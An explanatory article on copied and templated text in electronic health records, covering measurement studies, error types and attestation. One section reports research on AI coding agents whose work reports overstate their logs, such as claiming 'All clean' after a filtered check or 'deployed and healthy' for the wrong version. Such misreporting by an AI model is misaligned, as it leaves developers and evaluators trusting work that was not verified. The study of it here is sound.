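# Copied and templated documentation in health records and in AI agents' logs

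## What are copy-forward, templated text and attestation?

Copied and templated documentation is text that enters a record without anyone composing it for the event it describes. In health care, it appears when a clinician reuses an earlier note or when software fills a note with standard phrases and stored data. Clinicians and researchers have argued over the practice for about two decades because it saves a great deal of time, but the reused text can be wrong when someone signs it. AI systems now write records too. Ambient AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, and AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer, write accounts of what they did and found.

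### The progress note

A progress note is a clinician's dated and signed entry on how a patient is doing and what the team plans next. *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes* (Payne, Keller and colleagues, 2021) examines notes from two Seattle teaching hospitals whose bylaws require one every day. Residents (doctors in specialty training, here usually interns) and attending hospitalists (senior physicians who treat inpatients) write most of them. The template starts with the hospital day and the interval history, followed by medications, physical exam, laboratory results and "Assessment & Plan", where the author states the patient's problems and what to do about them. It also has an "Attending Statement" near the end for the supervisor.

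Only the author can open a note until it is signed. After that, many people read it. Nurses, physicians, administrators and others viewed 250 of the Seattle notes a total of 4,036 times. Nurses told the researchers that they relied on the notes to follow the day's plan and to talk with families. A night-shift nurse may be reading what the team decided on morning rounds more than twelve hours earlier, so even a freshly written note may be out of date. Dean (2018), in *EHR Copy and Paste and Patient Safety*, observed that many clinicians complain about the quality of electronic notes but still rely solely on them for decisions.

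The oldest use of the note is to help the care team remember. Residents in Seattle described writing for their "future selves", to keep track of what had happened and what still needed to be done.

Its second use is as evidence for payment. *Clinical Documentation in the 21st Century* (Kuhn, Basch and colleagues, 2015), a position paper of the American College of Physicians, traces how this came about in the United States. Physicians once set the charge for an ordinary visit by judging its difficulty or length, and little besides their word supported the bill. Guidelines issued in 1995 and 1997 then tied the level of payment to the items in the note. In the paper's words, this redefined the service as "not what was done, but rather what was documented". Physicians began to add lines such as "ten point review of systems was negative" to reach the required number of items.

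The note is also evidence in court. Kuhn and colleagues write that courts trust an unaltered record made at the time over the memory of a physician or patient. A written record would ordinarily be hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered as proof of what it asserts. *Rule 803. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay* (2018), in the Federal Rules of Evidence, makes an exception for a routine record if someone with knowledge made it, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time of the event. LSU Law's *Business Records Exception to Hearsay* applies the same conditions to medical charts. Copied text fits these conditions poorly, since the person who pastes a finding may have no personal knowledge of it and may paste it days later. This is an inference from the rule's wording, not a court's holding.

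These uses conflict. One clinician interviewed for *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record* (Corby, Ash and colleagues, 2025) called the note a "patient Wiki" because it has to serve so many purposes at once. A common saying in medical training, "If it wasn't documented, it wasn't done", encourages clinicians to write more. *It's time to change our documentation philosophy*, an article on neurology notes, supports a call to abandon the saying.

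### Ways of filling a note

Copy-paste means selecting text elsewhere in a patient's record and inserting it into a new note. Copy-forward starts the new note from the whole text of an earlier one, templates and formatting included, and leaves the author to edit what has changed. A clinician in the interviews by Corby and colleagues called copy-forward the backbone of inpatient charting, since it carries the plan from one member of the team to the next. No US federal regulation prohibits either, according to the American Medical Association in AMA's *Are copy/paste functions used in EHR documentation prohibited?*

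Templated text is text that software inserts. Some of it is data from the record, such as the medication lists, vital signs and laboratory results that the Seattle template imported automatically. The rest is standard phrases, such as a full set of normal examination findings that appears at one click. Kuhn and colleagues defend such shortcuts because physicians wrote normal findings in much the same words on paper, but they require the final, signed note to accurately reflect what happened in the encounter. The note's accuracy therefore depends on the author's review, because the click inserts the same findings whether or not the author examined the patient.

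Billing auditors use a harsher term, "cloned documentation." *Medical Record Cloning*, by Palmetto GBA, a contractor for Medicare (the US federal insurance program for older and disabled people), describes it as entries worded exactly like previous ones. The Medicare agency's own definition, which RACmonitor's *The Dangers of Cloning Around* reproduces, also covers entries that match another patient's record. A cloned note is therefore one nearly identical to an earlier note or to another patient's, whichever tool produced it. Usage is loose, and the AMA lists "cloning" as another name for the copy function itself. But the difference matters, because a physician who copies yesterday's note forward and then rewrites most of it has not produced a cloned note. Kuhn and colleagues add that rewording a normal finding merely to make it look unique does not improve the record.

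Note bloat is growth in a note's length from copied and templated text that adds little new information. Payne and colleagues describe how it can happen when an author copies yesterday's Assessment & Plan, adds today's assessment beneath it, and repeats this daily until the note becomes a running summary of the whole stay. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* reports that about half the text of a typical outpatient note duplicates earlier text.

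Provenance is the recorded origin of a piece of text: who or what wrote it, when, and from which source. Software often has these details. Dean noted in 2018 that the record system sold by Epic, a large American vendor, could identify every character in a note as typed, imported or copied. But readers may not easily see this information, and some of the clinicians Corby and colleagues interviewed still asked for a tool to mark copied passages and display their authors prominently.

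### A three-day example

In an invented case, a patient enters the hospital on Monday with pneumonia and receives the first dose of an antibiotic that morning. The resident types "Started antibiotics today." On Tuesday the resident copies the note forward, updates the temperature and laboratory results, and leaves that line unchanged. A colleague does the same on Wednesday.

| Day | Treatment | Line in the note | Status of the line |
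|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | First day of antibiotics | "Started antibiotics today" (typed) | True |
| Tuesday | Second day | "Started antibiotics today" (copied forward) | One day out of date |
| Wednesday | Third day | "Started antibiotics today" (copied forward) | Two days out of date |

The word "today" refers to the date at the top of the note, and copying the note forward changes that date but not the sentence. The result is a temporal error, a statement that was true when it was typed but is now out of date. A consultant who opens only Wednesday's note will think treatment began on Wednesday, and will expect a five-day course to end on Sunday instead of Friday.

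Real notes contain similar lines. Payne and colleagues found "Gen Surg to take to the OR today" in a note written the day after the operation. Another note still listed the plan "will obtain MRI", although the same note also contained the scan's results. For *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery*, Lee, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) spent about 100 hours observing a surgical service and watched a resident discover a note that contradicted itself. The resident had recorded the removal of a feeding tube in the assessment, but text copied from the day before still showed the tube in place. The resident called checking for such leftovers every time "quite tedious".

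Templated text can also introduce statements that were never true of the patient. A surgeon told Lee and colleagues about a note containing the words "closed with staples", carried over from another formatted note. The surgeon does not use staples on skin and knew the line was false, but had no time to correct it and did not tell the note's author.

### Attestation

An attestation is a signed or formal statement that someone did, saw or checked something. Any signature on a note is a weak one. A stronger form arises in teaching hospitals, where a resident may examine the patient and write the note while a supervising or "teaching" physician bills for the visit. Under the federal regulation published in the eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations, Medicare pays that physician's fee only if the physician was present during the key portion of the service, and the medical record must document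 the presence. (Exceptions cover certain primary care clinics and allow a video link at training sites outside metropolitan areas.)

Supervisors commonly meet the requirement by adding a short statement to the note, as UTHealth's *Teaching Physician Attestations* instructs. A sample statement in the American College of Emergency Physicians' *Teaching Physician Guidelines FAQ* begins with "I, Dr. X, personally saw the patient". Notes by residents or nurses may also serve as proof of who was in the room.

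A supervisor may use prewritten text for the statement. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, defines a "macro" in its claims manual as a command that generates predetermined text the user does not edit. A teaching physician may use a macro as the required personal entry if they add it personally in a password-protected system. Either the physician or the resident must also write something specific enough to show why this patient needed this service on this date. If both use only macros, the documentation is insufficient.

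The rule thus ensures some original text about the patient, but the sentence about the supervisor's presence can be identical in every chart. Lee and colleagues observed surgeons who relied on generic templates and standard attestations such as "as above". A reader can tell from those words that someone entered them under the surgeon's name, but not whether the surgeon had read the text above them.

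### An agent's log and an agent's report

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that plans a task and carries it out over many steps by running commands, editing files and operating other programs. Coding agents do this on software projects, often for so long that the developer who assigned the work does not follow every step.

An agent's work produces an event log and a work report. The system records the event log automatically as actions happen, with entries such as each command and its output. The agent writes the work report, which is its own account of what it did and found. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. It divides each report into claims (statements that someone can check) and classes a claim as unfaithful if the agent's own records contradict it or do not support it.

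One of their cases shows the same action in both forms. An agent ran Biome, a tool that checks code for errors and formatting problems, and filtered the output.

| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event log, command | Run Biome and keep only the output lines containing "Checked" |
| Event log, output | "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." |
| Work report | "All clean." |

The output shows that a check ran over 236 files and that the tool changed nothing. Because the filter would have dropped any line reporting an error, the output doesn't show that the tool found none, and a later check did find a formatting error. The agent's check was real, but the agent claimed more than the output supported.

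In another case, closer to the antibiotic example, an agent sent off a fix for a running service and reported the live version "deployed and healthy". The log did contain a healthy result, but it was for an older version of the code. Later checks showed that the old process was still running and the new build had not yet started. The agent had attached a true observation to the wrong version, much as the copied line was attached to the wrong day.

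Agents' reports also have more than one reader. Developers use them to decide whether to accept the work, and an agent that resumes the task in a new session may depend on them as its memory of what came before. Yang and colleagues warn that an automated evaluator that credits stated success may reward the report instead of the work, which is roughly like paying for what a clinical note contains. They found that unfaithful claims were common in the reports they sampled.

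Health records and AI agents' logs are comparable because both can contain fluent text written without the observation it implies, and a later reader cannot tell from the text whether the observation was made. A clinician can enter "lungs clear" after a careful examination or with just a click, and an agent can report "all clean" after a full check or a filtered one.

A reader who doubts an agent's report can compare it with the log, because the system usually records the agent's actions in full. Even so, Yang and colleagues had to leave some disputed claims unresolved because the records did not establish the state of the work. A reader who doubts a clinical note usually has no such record of the bedside examination. Hospital systems do keep event logs, and the one in Seattle recorded who wrote, modified, signed and viewed each note, but those entries describe what people did to the note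 and cannot show whether anyone listened to the patient's chest.

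## How much of a medical note is copied?

At the American medical centers that researchers have studied most closely, about half the text in clinical notes repeats earlier text about the same patient. The share that someone copied is harder to determine. It was about 15% in outpatient notes at one center and 46% in hospital notes at another. Clinicians work differently in the two settings, but studies also define duplication differently, and measured duplication in the same note can range from 55% to 75% depending on the method.

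### Three ways to measure duplication

The usual measure is the redundancy ratio:

redundancy ratio = characters that match earlier text ÷ all characters in the note

Some studies count words instead of characters. In *Evaluating Measures of Redundancy in Clinical Texts*, Zhang, Pakhomov and colleagues point out that the redundancy ratio is asymmetric. If all 500 characters of Tuesday's note reappear in a 1,000-character note on Wednesday, Wednesday's note is only 50% redundant, although it contains all of Tuesday's.

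The measured share of copied text in a note depends on which earlier notes researchers compare it with. Searching all of the patient's earlier notes finds even passages copied from an admission years ago. Comparing the note only with the one before it measures how much changed since the last visit or the previous day. Neither method shows how the matching text got there, so both also count normal examination findings that a template inserts every time.

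Epic's record software assigns each character in a note to one of 12 source categories. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) groups these into text that the author typed or dictated, text that the author copied, and templated text, which other studies call "imported". However, when a passage moves through several notes, Epic may attribute it to an intermediate author instead of the original one. Some extracts of the data are also less detailed. In *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use*, Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) used an Epic database at Stanford that lists the templates and earlier notes behind each note but does not mark which passages came from them, so they had to infer the passages by matching text.

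Suppose that Wednesday's note on the pneumonia patient in the earlier example has 1,000 characters, divided as follows.

| Passage | Characters | In any earlier note? | In Tuesday's note? | System's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and plan, carried forward from Tuesday | 400 | Yes | Yes | Copied |
| Home medications, pasted from Monday's note | 150 | Yes | No | Copied |
| Standard examination phrases | 200 | Yes | Yes | Templated |
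| Wednesday's laboratory results | 50 | No | No | Templated |
| Wednesday's assessment | 200 | No | No | Typed |

A search of all earlier notes finds 400 + 150 + 200 = 750 matching characters, or 75% of the note. A comparison with Tuesday's note alone misses the home medications and finds 600, or 60%. The system records 55% of the text as copied, 25% as templated and 20% as typed. The examination phrases raise both redundancy ratios even though nobody copied them. The system's templated share includes the laboratory results, which are new.

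Measured redundancy also depends on what counts as a match. *Redundancy in electronic health record corpora* gives the example of two seven-word sentences about a patient with gallbladder inflammation that differ only in the position of the word "acute". They score 100% on shared words but 73% when word order counts. Zhang and colleagues warn that aligning whole notes from start to finish grossly underestimates redundancy when the same sections appear in a different order. They instead compared five-word stretches and ignored very common words. The resulting scores correlated better with two physicians' ratings of the same sentences (0.82, against 0.76 for the older method). By this more forgiving measure, the outpatient notes of 178 Minnesota patients averaged 74% redundancy against all earlier notes.

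The measured share of copied text also depends on how it is averaged. *Evaluating the Impact of Text Duplications*, by Digan, Wack and colleagues, examined about 650,000 documents from a Paris hospital. Duplicated text made up 33% of all characters, but the average document was 25% duplicated and the average patient's record 28%. Long documents count for more in the first figure, and in this collection a larger share of their text was duplicated.

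### What the large studies found

The largest count is in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022). It covered every note on adult patients at Penn Medicine, a health system based in Philadelphia, from 2015 through 2020, a total of 104,456,653 notes on nearly two million people. A program moved a ten-word window through each note, one word at a time, and marked the ten words as duplicate if they had already appeared in the patient's record. It marked 50.1% of the 33 billion words in the notes.

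Ten words in a row seldom match by chance, but this method misses paraphrase, so Steinkamp and colleagues think their figure is probably too low. Searle, Ibrahim and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating Redundancy in Clinical Text*, scored successive notes from American and British hospitals with measures that also detect similar meaning, and got average redundancy scores between about 43% and 65%.

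At Penn, the duplicated share rose from 33.0% in notes from 2015 to 54.2% in notes from 2020. Some of that rise may come from the study's design, because the collection starts in January 2015. A note from that month had almost nothing earlier to match, while a note from 2020 could match up to six years of text. Penn also moved its hospitals to a different record system partway through this period. A rise is believable, since notes grew longer over the same years, but its size is doubtful.

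In the Penn notes, 54.1% of the duplicated text matched an earlier note by the same author (or an earlier part of the same note), and 45.9% matched a note by someone else. The program treated the most recent note containing the words as their source. If a resident pastes a consultant's paragraph on Monday and carries it forward on Tuesday, Monday's copy counts as another author's text and Tuesday's as the resident's own. The split therefore describes where authors probably found the text, which may not be where it originated. Text from a shared template can also be counted as copied from a colleague.

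*Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* measured redundancy against only the last note. It covered 2,704,800 notes from office visits in 46 specialties at Oregon Health & Science University. The median note grew 60%, from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018, and median redundancy rose from 47.9% to 58.8%. The researchers could calculate redundancy for only 1,052,445 notes, because they needed an earlier note by the same author from the patient's last visit in that specialty. The 58.8% therefore describes return visits to the same clinician, where repetition is most likely.

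The same study also used the record system's 2018 data on how note text was entered. On average, note authors typed 29.4% of the text and copied 14.7%, and templates supplied the other 55.9%. A typical return-visit note at the same center was 59% redundant, so much of the repetition must have come from templates that inserted the same words at each visit. The 59% figure is therefore not the share of text that was copied.

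Notes from eye clinics are even more repetitive. A comparison of consecutive ophthalmology notes found that they averaged 1,182 words and that less than a quarter of the text changed between visits, so a reader had to find what was new among about 900 unchanged words. The Plan changed most, but the Assessment and Plan together made up only a small part of the note.

The best-known figures for hospital notes come from the record system's own data on how text was entered. Wang, Khanna and Najafi (2017), in *Characterizing the Source of Text in Electronic Health Record Progress Notes*, analyzed 23,630 progress notes by 460 clinicians at a large academic medical center. According to a summary by ECRI (2017), a patient-safety organization, clinicians had typed 18% of the text in a typical note and copied 46%, and the system had imported the other 36%. An earlier conference abstract of the study,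 *How Original? Characterizing the Source of Text in Progress Notes*, gives slightly different shares (50% copied and 33% imported) and breaks the results down by role. Residents typed the least (11.8%) and copied the most (51.4%), but medical students and senior hospital physicians were within a few points of them. The analysis left out supervisors' attestations.

More recent hospital figures are no lower. Grattan and colleagues report that the copied share of residents' notes in one intensive care unit rose from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022. The share in the Oregon clinics, 15%, may be lower because outpatient visits are further apart, whereas a hospital team must write a full note every day about a patient whose history has not changed since the day before. Steinkamp and colleagues saw a similar pattern across note types at Penn. Daily progress notes and nursing care plans were mostly duplicate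 text, while notes about single events, such as a phone call or an operation, contained much less.

### Why clinicians copy

Clinicians mostly say they copy to save time. For *Exploring Provider Perceptions and Attitudes toward Copy–Paste and Copy–Forward in Clinical Documentation* (2025), Hudkins, Gold and colleagues surveyed medical students, trainees and faculty at one academic center between December 2022 and March 2023. Of the 913 respondents, 82% used copy-paste, 52% used copy-forward, and 86% believed the tools made them more efficient. On inpatient services with primary responsibility for the patient, 68% used copy-forward, compared with 14% in emergency departments, where there is often no recent note worth copying.

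Depending on the type of error, 59% to 70% of the same respondents thought that copy-paste made it worse, and 69% to 76% thought that copy-forward did. Most accepted copy-paste from their own notes (90%), but fewer accepted it from someone else's (61%). No more than 28% of the people invited at any level of training replied, so the exact percentages may not hold for the whole staff.

Corby and colleagues interviewed 22 volunteers from that survey. One faculty member called the tools "a survival mechanism", and another described copying more on busier days. A trainee said copying from oneself and others was the only way to function. Several called copying a "necessary evil", and some felt guilty about signing text they had not had time to check. Interviewees resented having to choose between seeing more patients and writing a careful note. The institution was discussing limits on copying at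 the time, which may have encouraged people to defend it. Only two residents or fellows took part, although residents write many of the notes.

Interviewees copied text to save time and because they valued continuity between team members. Some considered copying more accurate than retyping for material such as a radiology report, where a small change of wording could alter the meaning. Copying is also partly habit. Clinicians usually learned the tools from colleagues rather than in formal training, and some residents urged medical students to start practicing early.

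Steinkamp and colleagues put more of the responsibility on the record's design. In the software, each encounter gets a new document and each author writes a separate one, even when most of the facts are the same. A clinician who writes only what is new leaves the next reader to assemble the patient's story from many short entries. Phone notes at Penn, for example, contained an average of 42 new words each, so a reader would need about a dozen to collect 500. Copying keeps the story in one place but makes the note longer. On this view, duplication is a sensible response to a badly designed system, and banning it would leave the underlying need unmet.

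Grattan and colleagues conclude from earlier research, including the survey, that many clinicians think the benefits of copying outweigh the risks. The evidence for the main benefit, saving time, is weaker than clinicians' confidence suggests. Grattan and colleagues cite outpatient research in which copying did not help clinicians finish their notes sooner, and was sometimes associated with later completion or more after-hours work. This doesn't rule out a time saving, because overloaded clinicians may both copy more and finish later. In Grattan and colleagues' own intensive care data, residents' notes contained more templated text on days when the residents had more notes to write, but the copied share was almost unrelated to the number of notes (a correlation of 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Time pressure may better explain why clinicians adopted copying than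 how much they copy on a given day.

### Why duplication is not the same as error

A redundancy ratio measures how much text repeats, and repeated text can be correct. A penicillin allergy should appear in the same form in every admission note. In the pneumonia example, the outdated line "Started antibiotics today." adds 26 matching characters to Wednesday's note, as many as a correct allergy entry of the same length would add.

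The typed share also doesn't measure how much thought went into a note, although the conference abstract of the 2017 hospital study treats it as a guide. A physician may reread yesterday's plan, check it against the morning's results and rightly leave it unchanged, and typed text can be wrong.

Repeated text can waste a reader's time even when it is accurate. Cahoon and colleagues removed templated text and all but the first instance of copied passages from the charts of 1,000 Stanford patients, which cut the total text by 47.3%. In separate tests on liver transplant and obstetric records, language models extracted clinical facts about as accurately from the shortened notes as from the originals.

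Repeated lines that contain words such as "today" or "yesterday" are riskier than most because they can mislead a reader about dates. Digan and colleagues searched the Paris documents for eight such expressions and found them inside duplicated passages in 9,632 documents, about 1.5% of the collection. Nobody checked whether each passage was actually misleading.

On the Seattle wards, the median progress note was 66% similar to the previous day's. A person has to read copied text to find out whether it is wrong. Payne and colleagues had physicians review pairs of successive notes with the repeated text highlighted. Of 88 pairs, the reviewers judged that copying carried no risk in 65, minimal or some risk in 23, and major risk in none.

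## What errors does copying create and spread?

Most of the errors that researchers have found in copied text are omissions, such as a copied plan that does not mention a treatment the patient is receiving. Statements that contradict the record are less common, and out-of-date statements are rarer still. However, only out-of-date statements have a measured link to how much of a note is copied.

### Errors in intensive care notes

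The most detailed count comes from Grattan and colleagues, whose intensive care study covered 60,127 progress notes from 2017 to 2022. The researchers randomly selected 15 notes by residents from each month of 2022, then dropped seven of the 180 because the patient had left the unit that day. In the remaining 173, they highlighted the copied text and masked the rest. One reviewer compared the copied statements, where possible, with orders, laboratory values, radiology reports, consultants' recommendations and the medication administration record, which shows the doses a patient received. A statement counted as an error if it conflicted with evidence from these sources in the 24 hours before the note's final revision.

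The reviewer found 521 errors in 149 of the notes (86%), an average of about three per note.

| Type of error | Number | Copied text | What the record showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 320 | A plan with no mention of ampicillin | An active order for ampicillin every four hours |
| Commission | 143 | "holding quetiapine" | The patient was still receiving quetiapine, an antipsychotic |
| Temporal | 58 | Blood oxygen measure "improved today and stopping dobutamine" | The measure had since fallen, and the patient was back on dobutamine, a heart stimulant |

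The assessment and plan contained 450 of the errors, and the review of imaging contained the other 71. Within the plan, 86 errors were in a safety checklist that the team is supposed to go through every day.

Payne and colleagues found problems in a far smaller share of their Seattle notes, but their reviewers judged how misleading the repeated text was, so a drug missing from that text would seldom have counted. Treatment also changes faster in intensive care than on a general ward, so copied text there is more likely to be out of date.

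Grattan and colleagues also measured each resident's daily workload by the number of notes written, relative to that resident's own lightest and heaviest days. On busier days, notes tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.86) and a smaller share of their text was typed (−0.21). They did not report whether errors were also more common on busier days. The number of errors in a note was unrelated to its length or to how long the patient had been in the hospital.

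### Did copying cause these errors?

The study counted errors in copied text, but some of them would probably have occurred even if the residents had typed every word. The reviewer never checked the typed text, so the study has no error rate for typing to compare with. Even a check would have provided little text to compare, because only about 8% of a typical note in the sample was typed.

The problem is greatest for omissions. A resident who writes a plan from scratch can forget the ampicillin too, and studies that did not single out copying have found many omissions. Arsoniadis, Skube and colleagues examined the free-text part of handoff notes, which clinicians write when one team passes a patient to another. They found at least one error in 65% of the notes and an average of 1.7 per note, and most were omissions. *Lost in transcription*, a study of surgical ward rounds, compared what the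 team discussed with what went into the notes. Nearly a third of the discussion that mattered most to the patient's care was missing, while 4.2% of the notes contained something incorrect. Neither result gives a rate for uncopied text in intensive care, but both show that clinicians leave out a lot for reasons other than copying.

A comparison of paper and electronic notes suggests that electronic record software may affect false statements more than omissions. *Documentation in paper records more accurate than in EHRs, study finds*, from Becker's Hospital Review, describes a study of 500 progress notes from a Michigan hospital that switched from paper to electronic records in 2012. Physical examination findings were missing from 41.2% of the paper notes and 17.6% of the electronic ones, but the rate of inaccurate documentation was 4.4% on paper and 24.4% in the electronic record. This pattern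 is consistent with ready-made text filling gaps with statements that were sometimes untrue. However, the study did not separate copying from templates, and staff were still new to the electronic system.

Of the 521 errors, only temporal errors were more common in notes with a larger copied share. The correlation was weak, at 0.22, which when squared suggests that the copied share accounts for about 5% of the variation in temporal errors between notes. Omissions and errors of commission showed no relationship with the copied share. If copying had caused most of the errors, notes with a larger copied share should have contained more of them.

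This does not rule out copying as a cause of the errors. Every note in the sample had copied text in its assessment and plan, where most of the errors were, so there were no uncopied plans to compare with. The copied share of the whole note is also a poor measure of how carefully the resident edited the few lines that needed to change.

Some of the errors classed as errors of commission may have been text that was once accurate. One copied line read "No new imaging", although the patient had had two X-rays or similar studies in the previous 24 hours. The resident had copied the line from a note written two days before, when it may well have been true, but the reviewer classed it as an error of commission. "Holding quetiapine" might also have been accurate when it was first written. If many errors of commission began this way, out-of-date text accounts for more than 58 of the errors. Only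 one reviewer classified the errors, so nobody knows whether a second would have classified them the same way.

The total could be too low because the reviewer could not verify what patients had said about their symptoms, which would hide some errors. It could also be too high, since Grattan and colleagues acknowledge that an order placed shortly after the resident signed might have been counted as an error in the note. They did not assess whether any of the errors affected care.

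### The first measurements

The earliest counts come from US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals, and two appeared in 2003. In *Are Electronic Medical Records Trustworthy?*, Hammond, Helbig and colleagues examined 6,322 instances of copying at VA Puget Sound in Washington State. They graded the risk of each on a six-point scale, which Payne and colleagues later reused in Seattle.

| Code | Source of the duplicate | Effect on a reader | Risk |
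|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Artifact | Not misleading | None |
| 2 | Artifact | Minimally misleading | Minimal |
| 3 | Human | Not misleading | None |
| 4 | Human | Minimally misleading | Minimal |
| 5 | Human | Misleading | Some |
| 6 | Human | Clinically misleading | Major |

About one chart in ten contained high-risk copying. Hirschtick (2012) explains in *Sloppy and Paste* that "high-risk" covered the potential for fraud or a lawsuit as well as for harm to the patient, so the scale does not measure clinical error alone. In Seattle, a note whose whole History section came from the day before received a 5 partly because of the legal risk of fraud. The grades also depend on who assigns them. The main Seattle review found minimal or some risk in 26% of pairs, and another set of reviews found it in 5 of 29, or 17%.

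The other 2003 study, *Direct Text Entry in Electronic Progress Notes* by Weir, Hurdle and Felgar, counted input errors, which are mistakes made while entering text into the record. Grattan and colleagues describe their rate as three times higher, which implies about one error per copied note in the 2003 study. Much of the gap could come from what each study counted. Excluding omissions, the intensive care notes contained 201 errors, or 1.2 per note. The threefold difference is therefore poor evidence that copying has become more error-prone since 2003.

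Thielke, Hammond and Helbig followed up the Puget Sound work in *Copying and pasting of examinations within the electronic medical record*, using software to search 167,076 VA records for copied physical examinations. They considered these the riskiest kind of copying, because an examination is supposed to report what a clinician found that day. About 3% of examinations were copies, but 25% of patients' charts contained at least one. Both figures can be true because a chart holds many examinations. If the copies were distributed at random, a chart with ten examinations would have a 26% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.97¹⁰).

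### How copied text becomes wrong

Copying can make a true statement false without anyone changing its words, as with "Started antibiotics today". Temporal errors in the intensive care notes were slightly more common the longer a patient had been in the hospital (a correlation of 0.15), as one would expect if the team could copy old lines forward each morning. Many such lines are harmless. The Seattle reviewers rated the outdated line about surgery "today" a 4, for minimal risk. The line about dobutamine is more worrying because it described the opposite of the patient's current treatment.

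A copied plan can be wrong even when the patient's condition has not changed. *Copy and Paste* (Hersh, 2007) describes a 77-year-old woman who entered a teaching hospital with dehydration after chemotherapy. The admitting intern wrote in the last line of the note that the patient would receive heparin injections to prevent blood clots, but nobody ordered them. A new team took over the next day, and its intern pasted the plan into a new note. The same note then reappeared on four consecutive days, and a resident and an attending physician signed it each time. The patient went home without receiving any heparin and returned two days later with a clot in her lungs. Each copy made the omission harder to notice, because a colleague who read about heparin on the fourth day would naturally assume she was already receiving it.

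March, Scholl and colleagues (2016), in *Use of Electronic Health Record Simulation to Understand the Accuracy of Intern Progress Notes*, gave 31 interns an hour to review five days of simulated records on a patient with pneumonia and write a progress note. The researchers had planted several problems in the chart, including a missing heparin order and an antibiotic that would not work against the patient's bacteria. Fifteen interns reproduced at least one whole section of the previous plan unchanged. On average, the interns recognized 47% of the planted problems, and every intern missed at least one. Few noticed the missing heparin order, and only 14 noticed the antibiotic resistance.

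March and colleagues did not report whether the interns who copied missed more of these problems than the others. Their result shows how often new doctors overlook them even with an hour for one chart, although the interns had no real patient to examine, which may have changed how they worked.

Copying can also put text in the wrong person's chart. *"Copy and Paste" Notes and Autopopulated Text in the Electronic Health Records*, a case discussion on PSNet, a US federal health agency's patient-safety site, describes a 56-year-old man who was moving to another state and asked his clinic for his records. A physician who was new to the practice looked through the file first and found a cesarean section and a hysterectomy on the man's problem list, along with a detailed gynecological history. The entries had been there for several years. The clinic's staff discovered that the man's wife often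 came to his appointments and that someone had pasted her medical history into his record.

In a commentary on the case, Scott MacDonald of UC Davis Health describes two ways the error could have spread. An earlier physician may have entered the wife's history in the husband's problem list, from which the software pulled it into one note after another. Or the physician may have pasted it into a single note and copied that note forward. If the history was in the problem list, deleting it from a note would not have helped, because the software would have pulled it into the next one.

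This error caused only embarrassment and irritation, and the new physician could see immediately that it was wrong. MacDonald points out that a less obvious entry from another patient's chart could lead clinicians to treat a condition the patient does not have, or to withhold a drug because the other patient had a reason to avoid it. Clinicians interviewed by Corby and colleagues raised the further risk that a patient reading a note may see a stranger's confidential information.

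Copying also separates a statement from the person who made it. In the intensive care sample, 46% of notes contained text written by another author, and in 18 of the 173 notes, the entire physical examination was another author's. A reader who doubts a finding in one of those notes would ask the resident who signed it, but the resident may know only what a colleague wrote. Some of the clinicians Corby and colleagues interviewed said that they or others had copied from colleagues' notes without citing the source or checking whether the information was right.

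Hirschtick thinks the electronic signature makes this worse. He believes that signing a paper note by hand meant accepting responsibility for everything in it, whereas a mouse click seems to certify only that the text was copied accurately. He thinks this shifts responsibility to earlier authors whom the note does not name. He mentions a consultant's note that several authors copied forward for seven years. The comparison with paper is his impression as a physician, and he gives no measurements of how carefully people read the paper notes they signed.

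When a copied entry doesn't show its source, readers can mistake repetition for independent confirmation. In Hirschtick's main case, a 78-year-old man came to an emergency department with chest pain. His record listed "PE" among his past illnesses, and the physician took this to mean pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. After tests ruled out a heart problem, the physician ordered a CT scan to look for another clot. The patient said he had never had a clot. Nearly a decade earlier, "PE" had stood for "physical examination", and someone had probably pasted it under the wrong heading. Later authors copied it forward, and it eventually reached the problem list.

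By then many notes agreed on the diagnosis, but they all depended on one misplaced abbreviation. Suppose a physician who takes a fresh history wrongly records a past embolism once in 100 patients. Three physicians working independently would all make that mistake about once in a million patients. If two of them copy the first, all three notes are wrong once in 100 patients. A reader who sees three matching notes cannot tell whether they were written independently or copied.

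The emergency physician corrected the record to say that the patient had never had an embolism. Hirschtick doubted that this would settle the matter, because the diagnosis had been "confirmed numerous times" in the record and refuted only once. The next author might copy the diagnosis from an older note.

### How long can an error last?

Grattan and colleagues checked individual notes, so their results do not show how many later notes repeated each error. A simple calculation illustrates what the answer depends on. Suppose an error enters one note, each new note starts as a copy of the last, and each new author has the same probability *q* of noticing the error and removing it. The error is certain to be in the first note, has a probability of 1 − *q* of being in the second, (1 − *q*)² of being in the third, and so on. Adding these up gives the average number of notes that contain it:

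1 + (1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)² + … = 1/*q*

The probability that the error survives ten copies is (1 − *q*)¹⁰.

| Chance that each new author removes the error (*q*) | Average number of notes containing it | Chance that it survives ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.1% |
| 20% | 5 | 11% |
| 5% | 20 | 60% |

These values of *q* are invented. The nearest thing to a measurement comes from the simulation, where the interns recognized 47% of the planted problems. If an error had a 47% chance of being removed at each copy, it would survive ten copies only about 0.2% of the time. But the interns had an hour for one patient and knew it was an exercise, and some of them may have noticed a problem without correcting the text. A resident with a full list of patients has far less time. MacDonald observes that properly reviewing pasted text can take longer than documenting the current examination from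 scratch, which gives a busy author little reason to review it.

The calculation also assumes that all errors are equally easy to spot. Suppose instead that half of them have a 50% chance of removal at each copy and the other half a 5% chance. About 30% of errors then survive ten copies, nearly all of them from the group that is hard to spot. If every error had the average chance of removal, 27.5%, only about 4% would survive. An error that has already lasted through many notes is therefore likely to last through the next one. The hysterectomy is an exception, because it survived for years even though any attentive reader would have caught it. This suggests that hardly anyone was reading that part of the chart.

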